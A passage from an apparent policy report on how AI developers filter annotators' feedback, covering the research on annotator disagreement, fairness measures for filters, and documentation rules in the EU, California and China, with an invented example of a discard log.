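Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested how well GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, could identify sexist comments. On the Moroccan test comments, it agreed 83–85% of the time with the two annotators who called more than half of the comments sexist, but 73% of the time with the third, who called 35% of them sexist.

If a developer deleted every label that GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed with, the third annotator would lose 27% of their labels and the other two only 15–17%, although all three had passed the same quality checks. Nobody used the model as a filter in this study. Smaller models that Bazaid and Zubiaga trained on the annotators' own labels agreed with each of the three at rates within three percentage points of one another. The choice of model would therefore determine how unevenly the deletions were spread among annotators.

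Whose judgements are lost also depends on the subject of the comments. The researchers examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra called sexist, contrary to both the majority of annotators and the smaller models. Of these, 35 were religious advice or rules about modesty, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 "not sexist". The study can't establish whether the model is biased against religious content or understands gender norms differently. Either way, a filter built on it would often overrule annotators who see such comments as ordinary religious advice.

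Effects on particular groups of chatbot users are harder to study because companies often don't know users' backgrounds. A filter that ignores hedged complaints could well discard more feedback from people whose culture favours indirect criticism. This is a guess, and there seems to be no public data to test it.

### How much a person's background explains

Other research suggests that demographics explain little of why annotators disagree. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets with about 147,000 labels from 2,614 US annotators. The labels covered offensiveness, politeness, safety, sentiment and intimacy. The researchers trained a language model to predict each person's answers from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an ID number.

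When the model had been trained on other answers from the same annotator, demographic details improved its predictions somewhat, but the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding the details to the ID number made no substantial difference. For annotators whose answers were not in the training data, the details barely helped. The earlier improvement had come mostly from annotators with a unique combination of age, gender, race and education, which identified them as an ID number would.

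In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and a partly different team had also found that demographics added nothing once the model was given each annotator's identity. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what one person thinks from the average of her group. But Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than ID numbers did.

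A developer has reason to check its filters for group effects even when group membership barely predicts individual answers, because a small difference between groups can still decide a vote. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another, equally large group find a joke offensive. Group membership then explains only 1% of the variation in individual answers, but if many members of each group voted separately, the two groups would almost certainly reach opposite verdicts.

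In three datasets studied in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), no single characteristic, such as gender or age, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. But individual differences largely cancel out when many people's answers are averaged, while a difference that a whole group shares does not. If the individual differences are independent and have variance σ², their average over n people has variance σ²/n, which is a hundredth of σ² for 100 people.

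The researchers then told language models about each annotator's background and asked the models to reason about it. Accuracy on individual answers barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.8%, but the squared error between the average prediction for each text and the annotators' average answer fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of this gain may arise simply because a model given no information about the annotators has little basis for varying its answer between them, so its average tends to be close to all "yes" or all "no".

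These studies answer different questions. A developer shouldn't guess Ruth's opinion from her religion or treat her as a spokeswoman for everyone of her faith, but it still needs demographic figures to see what a filter does across thousands of people. Those figures will also miss some losses, because people with an unusual opinion may be spread across every age, race and religion.

### Answers that may not be preferences

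The strongest case for filtering is that some answers don't reflect real opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people often answered the same political question differently months later. Many seemed to have no settled view and to have answered only because they were asked. Later researchers found that people also form preferences on the spot, depending on the question's wording and whatever comes to mind. If much human feedback is like this, a developer that preserves every dissenting answer may be preserving noise.

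To see how common this is, the researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In each case, someone had given the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers judged that in 25 cases, such as exchanges of greetings, there was nothing to have a real preference about. In another 14, the person could reasonably have judged the answer by different standards on different occasions. One person gave a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it looked balanced at first and evasive later. Four cases looked like misreadings, and only one looked like an unsettled but genuine view. These are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the annotators what they had been thinking. The sample also includes only inconsistent ratings, so it can't be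 used to estimate how many ratings overall reflect no real preference.

The effect on safety labels is more troubling. In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating), and filtering for consistency flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts.

That figure probably overstates the effect of the filter alone. The paper's appendix describes simulated votes by panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from the whole pool, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of PluriHarms' 150 prompts (about 11%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (about 7%). These percentages add up to almost exactly the headline figure, which may therefore count both changes. If so, removing the less consistent half would flip about one verdict in nine, which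 is still a large effect for a step that a developer might describe as cleaning.

The way the researchers measured inconsistency in PluriHarms also matters:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random batches of her ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's ratings vary as much within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, as they do in general. She could be answering at random, or she could be judging each prompt on its details. For example, she might give a low harm rating to a question about how schools store grades and a high one to a request for a particular child's records. Someone who rates everything about privacy as harmful will look more consistent, so blanket rules may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

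In an analysis of PluriHarms, annotators' race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent they were. A consistency filter therefore probably wouldn't remove one demographic group much more often than another, though the analysis included only 97 annotators and could have missed small effects.

This evidence supports filtering, because a developer learns very little about a rater's values from a score she would have changed from 10 to 100 on another day. But removing such scores also makes the labels stricter, which is a reason to examine the filter. A check for demographic effects would not reveal that the filter had changed what counts as harmful. The developer would have to compare the verdicts before and after filtering, then defend the stricter standard as a decision about safety.

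Consistency checks also fail to detect annotators who understand the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, and removing either would be a mistake. A clearer question would be better, though instructions can go too far. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study in which researchers worked hard to make people agree about violence on television. They succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

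### Separating noise from group disagreement

A developer doesn't have to choose between keeping all disagreement and treating all of it as error. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, adapted MACE, the method that scores annotators by how often they seem to be doing the task. MACE assumes one right answer per item, while NUTMEG allows one per group. The probability that an annotator from group k gives answer a is:

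P(a | t_k) = θ · [a = t_k] + (1 − θ) · ζ(a)

This is MACE's formula with t_k, her group's answer to the item, in place of the single true answer. As before, θ is her competence and ζ is her mix of answers when she isn't paying attention. Besides the labels, the software needs a list of who belongs to which group.

NUTMEG can help someone like Ruth. MACE treated her 25 extra "unsafe" flags as a sign that she wasn't paying attention. If a whole group of annotators flagged the same 25 chats, NUTMEG could treat those chats as unsafe by that group's standard and give her a high competence score. But this works only if the developer has recorded the right group. If the people who share her standard have the same religion but the developer grouped annotators by age, she will still look like a spammer.

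The researchers first tested the method on simulated data, with 150 annotators split 80–20 into a majority and a minority, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that produce a single label lost more of the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its competence scores correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulation favours NUTMEG because the simulated annotators behave exactly as the model assumes, with everyone who pays attention giving their group's one answer.

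The judgements of small groups are still harder to recover. With five labels per item, NUTMEG recovered 92% of a group's answers when the group made up 30% of the annotators. For a group of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well. This is partly because, if a developer picks five annotators at random, there is a 59% chance that none of them will belong to a group of that size. Deliberately including members of small groups is cheaper than tripling the number of labels for every item.

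Ivey and colleagues trained models on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping the annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels matched each group's answers better than models trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or the raw answers. For offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly. The researchers think opinions on offensiveness varied for reasons other than group membership, such as whether people consider swearing in a friendly comment offensive.

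NUTMEG also repeats the original problem within each group. A woman who disagrees with most women is as likely to look incompetent under NUTMEG as Ruth was under MACE. This would probably happen often, given how much people within each group disagreed in the study by Ali and colleagues.

Recovering a group's answers also doesn't guarantee that the finished model will reflect them, because an ordinary reward model still merges everyone's preferences into one score. A method called MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group and tries to improve results for the group that is worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) tested it on film reviews, with a simulated majority that liked positive reviews and a simulated minority that liked short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. The paper's own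 method needs less data from each group because it learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data. Answers from the resulting model won up to 20% more often in comparisons. Even so, any such method will work less well if a filter shrinks an already small group.

### One filter, several measures

Suppose a developer has 1,000 annotators, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one. A filter removes 45 people (5%) from the large group and 12 (12%) from the small one. The small group loses fewer people but a larger share of its members, so whether this looks like a problem depends on the measure.

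| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier is removal for the small group? | 12% / 5% | 2.4 times |
| How do the chances of staying compare? | 88% / 95% | 0.93 |
| How many extra people does the small group lose? | 12% − 5% | 7 in every 100 |
| How far does its share of the pool fall? | 100/1,000, then 88/943 | From 10% to 9.3% |
| Could the gap be chance? | Fisher's exact test | About a 1% probability |
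| Did the filter remove careful people? | Removal rates among careful annotators only | Unknown without other evidence |

The ratio of 0.93 easily passes the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of a disparate effect. The rule works reasonably well when an employer rejects most applicants, but it is a poor test of a filter that keeps nearly everyone, because both retention rates will be close to 100%. In this example, the filter could remove 24% of the small group, almost five times the rate for the large group, and still pass. Under the agencies' guidelines, smaller gaps can also matter if they are statistically and practically significant.

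The removal ratio has the opposite weakness. If a filter removes one person in 1,000 from one group and three in 1,000 from another, the ratio is 3, but hardly anyone is affected. A developer should therefore report the number of people affected alongside either ratio.

Repeated filtering can also hide a large effect. Suppose the vendor screens annotators and later checks their finished work, and the developer then applies its own filter. If each step removes 5% of what remains of the large group and 12% of what remains of the small one, each passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.93. Together they keep 86% of the large group and 68% of the small one, a ratio of 0.795, which fails. If the vendor and the developer each test only their own steps, neither will notice the failure.

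These ratios can't show whether the removals were justified. If all 12 people from the small group were spammers, the filter worked correctly, and the more useful question is why the vendor recruited so many spammers from that group. If ten of them were careful, the filter made a serious mistake. Someone would have to read the discarded work to tell these cases apart.

The ratios are also based on counts of people, so they don't show which opinions were lost. A filter could remove people from both groups at the same rate and still delete mostly votes for the apology. To measure that loss, the developer would have to compare the answers before and after filtering, within each group and overall.

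### Whether discrimination law protects freelance annotators

In the United States, discrimination law often doesn't protect annotators. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers employees and job applicants but not independent contractors. Courts look at how much control a company has over the work, so an annotator whose contract calls her a freelancer may legally be an employee. She would have to establish that before a court considered her claim about the filter that discarded her feedback. Title VII also doesn't cover foreign citizens who work outside the United States, so an annotator in Nairobi couldn't sue an American developer under it.

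Freelancers can use Section 1981, a federal law that bans racial discrimination in contracts. But they must prove intent to discriminate, and a filter may have a disparate effect without any such intent. Some local laws offer broader protection, and New York City's human rights law has expressly covered freelancers since 2020. Federal enforcement has weakened even for employees. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate effects, though the order didn't take away workers' own right to sue under Title VII.

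European law is more favourable. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU rules against discrimination at work can protect self-employed people who do the work personally. The case concerned a freelance video editor who lost his work for Poland's public broadcaster after publishing a video supporting same-sex couples. The EU rules also cover neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the company can justify them. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers people with a contract to do work personally, which includes some freelancers but not those genuinely running their own business.

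Even where these laws apply, they mainly protect access to work and pay. If a developer pays Ruth in full and then deletes her judgement, she will struggle to show that the deletion harmed her as a worker. Users who give feedback for free aren't in a working relationship. The law also doesn't protect every group that a filter might affect. For example, the annotators whom a consistency filter removes for their erratic and often permissive ratings may have nothing in common except how they rate.

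## What developers must document about discarded feedback

Without a record of what a filter removed, nobody can check whether it discarded feedback unfairly. Outsiders can't see what records commercial developers keep, and academic researchers usually report very little about filtering.

### What researchers report

In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues studied how researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind today's chatbots, describe their annotation work. They searched the field's main publications from 2018 to 2025 for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation or human evaluation, then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers.

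| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| Source of the annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Guidelines that others could reuse | 34.1% |
| Any filtering after annotation | 25.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

The figure for filtering combines 215 of 766 tasks up to 2021 with 454 of 1,901 tasks since then. The count is generous because any mention of quality control or filtering was enough. A team that wrote "we removed low-quality annotations" counted as reporting its filter, even if it gave no threshold, reason or number of people removed.

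The other 75% are harder to interpret because, under the coding rules, a team that didn't mention filtering got the same "no" as one that trusted its experts and kept all their work. Readers often can't tell these cases apart either. Two people reading the same paper agreed on whether it reported filtering only slightly more often than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.194). Gemini agreed more closely with the answers people settled on after discussion (alpha of 0.602), but the 25% is still best taken as a rough estimate.

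Outvoting is also hard to trace. Researchers reported using majority voting for 336 tasks and keeping the disagreement as a distribution of labels for only 14. For about three-quarters of tasks, they described no method for settling disagreements, though this includes tasks with only one annotator per item.

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. To test its effect, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that were reported. The average score had been rising since 2018, rose slightly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. They therefore found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial jump, and it may only have formalized practices that were already spreading.

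Researchers reported some details more often after 2022. The share of tasks with reusable guidelines doubled from 20% to 40%, and the share with some information about pay rose from 38% to 63%. But the share with reports of filtering fell from 28.1% to 23.9%, so a general checklist didn't get more teams to describe their filters. The drop may be because crowdsourcing fell from 47% of tasks to 25%, and researchers seem to report filtering mainly when they use crowdworkers.

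The study also gives a good example of how to report a discard. To test Gemini, the researchers chose 61 papers and read them themselves, then left out 20 because they couldn't agree on how many annotation tasks a paper contained or because its structure was too complicated. This probably made the test easier for Gemini, but readers can take that into account because the researchers reported the number of papers they left out and the reasons.

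### What happens to the raw data

Developers must document the answers a filter removed as well as describe the filter. Fleisig and colleagues could use only two of 22 datasets to test spam filters. Many of the other 20 had no record of who the spammers were, and in three cases the original team had removed only one annotator.

Fleisig and colleagues asked the original teams for unfiltered data and found that spammers' answers are "regularly lost over time". In four cases, somebody had identified the bad annotators but the data was no longer available. One was Phrase Detectives, the online game in which some players had admitted to spamming. A researcher who wanted to check whether MACE also picked out honest players with unusual opinions would have to find another dataset.

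Discarded feedback can be lost without anyone hiding it. A research team has little reason to store answers it considers worthless, and its members change jobs. But the loss protects the filter from criticism, because only the answers it kept remain.

### Datasheets and their questions

Researchers have proposed standard forms to prevent such gaps. The best known comes from *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that every dataset come with written answers to a list of questions, much as an electronic component comes with a specification sheet. The questions include whether the creators cleaned the data, with "removal of instances" among the examples, whether they saved the raw data and where people can get it, and whether the cleaning software is available.

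Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) wrote a more specialised list, *CrowdWorkSheets*, for data from annotators. Teams that use it explain how they defined and measured annotation quality, whether they analysed disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the final labels. They also state whether annotators can later withdraw their data.

Good answers to both lists would give readers most of what they need to know about a filter, but a developer can also answer truthfully while revealing little. NVIDIA, which excluded about half of the annotations collected for HelpSteer2, could have truthfully answered the datasheet's question about cleaning with "yes, we removed unreliable annotations". Both lists are voluntary, and neither has a standard field for how many judgements each rule removed or who approved the rule.

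OpenAI went further in one respect in August 2025, when it published *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec*. The company had asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants. It announced the changes it had made as a result, described suggestions it had not adopted and explained why, and released the data.

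OpenAI's account of the public proposals it declined for a policy document is unusual, because companies that consult the public often report only the advice they took. It also shows that a developer can decline public input openly without much harm to itself. But a similar account of training data would have to explain what happened to millions of separate judgements, most of which nobody at the company ever read.

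### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats some uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. A company that develops a system for one of these uses and puts it on the market is called the provider. The provider must properly manage the data used to develop the system and keep documents showing that it has done so.

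Article 10(2) contains the main rule on data. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to have suitable practices for "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". This list is broad enough to cover almost any way of discarding a judgement. Deleting or reversing a vote is a form of cleaning, and majority voting is a form of aggregation.

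Article 10 concerns how providers handle data, while Article 11 and Annex IV set out what they must document. Under point 2(d) of Annex IV, the technical documentation must describe, where relevant, "labelling procedures (e.g. for supervised learning), data cleaning methodologies (e.g. outliers detection)". If a company trained a high-risk system on human ratings and kept only the three closest scores for each item, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, it would be hard to argue that the documentation could omit this filtering step.

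But Annex IV requires the provider to describe the method, not its results. The provider could accurately describe its rule and threshold without mentioning that the rule had removed half of the judgements, or most of those from one region. Article 10 separately requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A careful provider might do this before and after filtering, but the text doesn't require the comparison.

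Article 17 also requires providers to have written procedures for data "filtration", "aggregation" and "retention", among other things. It sets no minimum period for keeping the data itself, but Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The Act also requires them to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but these record what the finished system does in use, not how the company filtered its training data.

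ADVISORI's *Training data, bias detection and data quality for high-risk AI systems* explains that the documentation must be available to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that inspect products. Under Article 74, they can also demand access to the datasets "used for the development" of a high-risk system. These seem to include the judgements a provider filtered out, because running a filter over a judgement is one way of using it in development. A provider might still hand over only the filtered dataset and argue that it never used the rest, and regulators can't inspect the raw file if the provider has already deleted it.

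An annotator filter could sometimes be a high-risk system itself. Annex III of the EU AI Act includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or helps decide whether to end their contracts, which fairly describes software that suspends annotators. A vendor that uses a model to do this might fall under the Act, while one that uses a simple fixed rule could argue that the rule isn't AI.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the dates

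None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation is dated July 8, 2026, and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it took effect on July 27, six days before the duties were originally due to start.

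| High-risk system | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into products that EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the date for Annex III systems, and *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), from the law firm Lewis Silkin, gives both dates. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Those sections include Articles 10, 11, 17 and 18, so the rules on data, documentation, procedures and ten-year storage are all delayed.

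The delay matters more for discarded feedback than for many other subjects, because a company can still write a missing policy in 2027 but can't recover judgements it deleted in 2026. In general, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply will come under them only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that releases a hiring tool before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may never have to document how it filtered the feedback.

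According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones ("small mid-caps"). This is a reasonable way to reduce paperwork, but some labelling vendors and start-ups may provide less detail than large developers, even though the same filter can do just as much damage in a small company.

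### General-purpose models

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on what the AI Act calls general-purpose models, which have separate rules. These rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before that date into compliance.

Annex XI requires developers to document the type and origin of their training data, how they obtained and selected it, and their "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". They must also document the "key design choices" in training and the reasons for them. A decision to drop every preference that a reward model contradicts is both a curation method and a key design choice.

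Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Its Model Documentation Form has boxes for the information listed in the annex. The developer explains how it obtained and selected data, including its annotation methods, and describes processing steps such as cleaning in general terms. The suggested length for each of these answers is a few hundred words. That is enough to name the main filters used on human feedback, but not to give the threshold and effect of every filter, especially as the same boxes must also cover trillions of words from the web.

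The form has no separate box for human feedback, so a developer could easily say little about preference data. The developer could spend nearly all of its answer on removing duplicates and advertisements from web pages, which make up far more of the data, and mention human feedback only in passing. Adding a separate box would be a small change and would give regulators a reason to ask follow-up questions.

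Developers provide the documentation on request to national regulators and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version, which covers curation methods but may be too general to show what happened to dissent. A company that adapts a chatbot for screening job applicants could therefore describe its own data cleaning in detail but know almost nothing about the filters used to build the original model.

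Developers must also publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission's template mainly covers sources, such as websites, licensed collections and user data. Its section on processing deals with copyright and the removal of illegal content, so a reader would learn little about discarded preferences.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act. Teams that release open models or data, including NVIDIA and Skywork, have nevertheless published some of the most detailed accounts of filtering, though the law did little to bring this about.

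### California's law on training data

Since January 1, 2026, California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) has required developers whose generative AI is available to Californians to publish documentation about their training data on their websites. The central requirement is a "high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses twelve listed topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

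One of the twelve required disclosures is "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets". The developer must also state what the cleaning was for. The law counts fine-tuning and testing as training, so it should cover human preferences as well as text from the web. For datasets with labels, the developer must describe the types of labels.

A sentence such as "we filtered human ratings to improve their quality" would probably satisfy AB 2013, which doesn't require developers to disclose their thresholds, their methods or how many judgements they removed. The sentence would confirm that a filter existed and give its purpose, but Ruth couldn't tell from it whether her kind of answer was likely to be kept. Bahrad Sokhansanj fairly describes the law as "modest on its face" in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

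Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's AI training-transparency law, arguing that the required public summary would violate the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to give away trade secrets and the First by compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

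That was a ruling on a temporary order, so it didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight First Amendment Institute's page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief it filed there in July in favour of greater transparency. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in the year and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

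The case matters for filters because their details are more sensitive than a list of data sources. A competitor could copy a good cleaning method, and a spammer could use a published threshold to avoid detection. If xAI defeats a requirement to publish even a general summary, a state would struggle to require the publication of filtering rules. Even if xAI loses, courts might still reject a much more detailed law. A confidential report to a regulator would be easier to defend because it wouldn't reveal the method to competitors.

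### China's standard for data annotation

China has the most detailed rules on individual judgements. *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and other companies helped draft it. It explicitly covers preference data, in which people score or rank several answers to the same prompt.

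The standard divides the work among annotators, reviewers, arbitrators and supervisors, and nobody may both annotate and review within the same task. If annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision and the organisation must record it. Labels that the arbitrator doesn't approve are discarded or sent back to be redone.

When checkers find a faulty annotation, the organisation has to correct it and record the correction item by item. The entry must include:

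- who made the original annotation and who corrected it;
- the original and the corrected content;
- the time of each.

The organisation must also record who checked the data, when, what problems they found and what they did about them. The annotation platform needs logs detailed enough to trace how the data was processed. Under these rules, if a company reversed Ruth's vote, its files should still show that she had preferred the apology. Neither the AI Act nor AB 2013 requires anything this specific.

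The details the standard requires for each correction don't include the reason, the rule or the threshold. The organisation must also void a whole batch of safety annotations if more than 5% fail a check, and a whole batch of ordinary annotations if a spot check finds illegal or harmful content. If 51 annotations failed in a batch of 1,000 safety annotations, the organisation would discard 949 that had passed, and the standard doesn't require a separate entry for each of them.

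Good records don't necessarily protect dissent. The arbitrator has to produce one final result, and the standard has no procedure for keeping two reasonable answers. In the introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, its English translation of the 2024 draft, Georgetown University's research centre CSET points out that the draft's idea of safety included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A log that links each rejected answer to a named annotator could help that person challenge a mistake, but it could also show the authorities who gave politically unacceptable answers.

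The standard is recommended and sets no penalties, but China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI give it more force. They require companies to write clear annotation rules, check samples for accuracy, and explain their annotation rules to regulators who ask. According to CSET's translation of a companion standard, companies may use the two standards together, and the companion supports the registration and testing of AI services. A company that wants approval therefore has a practical reason to follow both.

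### Who sees the records, and what happens on breach

| Rule | Who can see the record | How long the developer must keep it | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Regulators | 10 years | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, once the duties apply |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office and national regulators on request; business customers get part of it | 10 years under the voluntary code | Commission fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, since August 2026 |
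| California's AB 2013 | Anyone | Not stated | No penalty in the act, though the state could try its unfair competition law |
| China's annotation standard | The client, and outside assessors | Not stated | None in the standard; regulators can act under the 2023 rules |

EU fines are capped at the higher of the two amounts for most companies and at the lower for small ones. Before imposing a fine, a regulator would have to notice that a company had failed to meet its legal duties, which will be difficult if the document it receives describes a filter in two accurate sentences. The AI Act gives regulators the power to ask for more, so detecting a failure depends largely on whether their staff know what to ask.

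California's documentation is the only kind in the table that annotators and users can freely read, and it is the least detailed. The more detailed Chinese records stay with companies and assessors. Some of this difference is justified, because publishing individual answers would expose annotators and help people cheat. But developers could safely publish totals, such as the share of judgements that each type of filter removed, and none of these rules requires them to. People who want to know what happened to their own feedback must rely on data protection or labour law.

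### A sample discard log

A discard log would fill most of these gaps. It needs one entry for each run of a filter and one line for each judgement affected. In the invented example below, a developer has received 20,000 preferences from 400 annotators, including Ruth, and wants to remove mistakes before training a reward model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Committee check, version 3 (a judgement filter) |
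| Purpose | Remove mistaken choices from training data |
| What the annotators were asked for | Their own preference on questions of taste; the correct choice on questions of fact |
| Data received | 20,000 judgements: 12,000 on fact and 8,000 on taste |
| Earlier removals | The vendor rejected 1,000 judgements before delivery |
| Rule and threshold | Flag a choice if at least four of six named reward models prefer the other answer |
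| Judgements flagged | 1,500 on fact (12.5%) and 900 on taste (11.3%) |
| Human check | New annotators, who couldn't see the models' scores, reviewed 100 of each at random and found 86 mistakes on fact and 30 on taste |
| Decision | Delete the 1,500 on fact; keep the 900 on taste |
| Estimated errors | About 210 sound judgements deleted and 270 mistakes kept |
| Effect on opinions | Share choosing an apologetic refusal: 30% before the filter, 12.5% if all flagged votes were deleted, 30% after the decision |
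| Effect on groups | Deleted 7.2% of judgements by native English speakers and 8.4% of those by others; 90 annotators gave no answer |
| Effect on pay | None |
| Approved by | Head of training data, October 14, 2026 |
| Raw data | Stored separately, with the deletion date and the names of staff who have access |
| Used in | Reward model 8 and every model trained with it |
| Contact for challenges | A named team at the developer, not only the vendor |

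The human check is the most useful field. The filter flagged similar shares of the choices on fact and on taste, so a log with only those percentages would make it seem to work equally well on both. In the sample, 86% of the flagged choices on fact were mistakes, compared with 30% on taste. Deleting the flagged choices on taste would have removed about 630 sound judgements along with 270 bad ones.

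These estimates are rough because they come from small samples. With 14 sound judgements in a sample of 100, the true number among the 1,500 deleted could plausibly be from about 130 to 330. The developer could narrow the range by checking more of the deleted judgements, and should do so if the decision is close.

One field records what annotators were asked to provide. Readers can use it to check for the mismatch that worried Coyne, where a developer says it gives annotators one role but filters their work in a way that doesn't fit that role.

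Below this entry, the log would have a line for each of the 2,400 flagged judgements. Ruth's might read: "Judgement 04417, annotator 231, preferred the apology, five of six models disagreed, flagged October 12, kept October 14 as a question of taste." The line includes a reason for the decision, which the Chinese list of corrections lacks. It also replaces Ruth's name with a number. Somebody has to hold the key that links names to numbers in order to answer any question from her, but the engineers who run the filter don't need it.

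Some methods of discarding feedback need slightly different log entries. The developer should record both the original and new labels for a reversed vote, the weight for a down-weighted one, and the full vote count for majority voting. If the developer changes the training formula to account for an assumed 20% of labels being wrong, no individual judgement is removed, so there may be no individual entries to write. The developer should instead record the assumed error rate, the evidence for it, and how much this rate changes the predicted share of people who prefer each answer.

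Keeping such a log adds little cost. Skywork's filter discarded 14 million preference pairs, more than most developers are likely to collect from people. At 200 bytes per pair, a log of them all would take up 2.8 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Software already has to identify each judgement it discards, so it can write the log entry then. The human checks cost more, but a developer needs them anyway to know whether its filter works.

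The need for secrecy is a better objection, but it applies to only a few of the fields. The developer could keep the threshold and the names of the reward models confidential while the filter is in use, and still publish the totals, the results of the human check and the effect on opinions. An annotator could see her own lines in the log, and a regulator or auditor could see everything. Storing rejected answers for years also creates a privacy risk, so the log needs a deletion date, with an exception for data about a decision that someone is challenging.

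The developer needs information from the vendor to complete the entry for earlier removals. In this example, the developer knows only that the vendor rejected 1,000 judgements. To find out whether they were spam, it would need the vendor to keep the same kind of log and hand it over with the data. This is simplest to arrange when the two companies sign the contract.

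## Data protection and labour rights of the people whose feedback is discarded

A discard log helps Ruth only if someone is required to show her the entries about her. Two EU laws come closest to requiring this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about themselves, and the Platform Work Directive adds rights for people who get paid work through an app or website. Both laws help most when an annotator has lost pay or access to her account. If a developer pays Ruth in full and then deletes her vote for the apology, she may have no right to an explanation under either law.

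### Whether a rating is personal data

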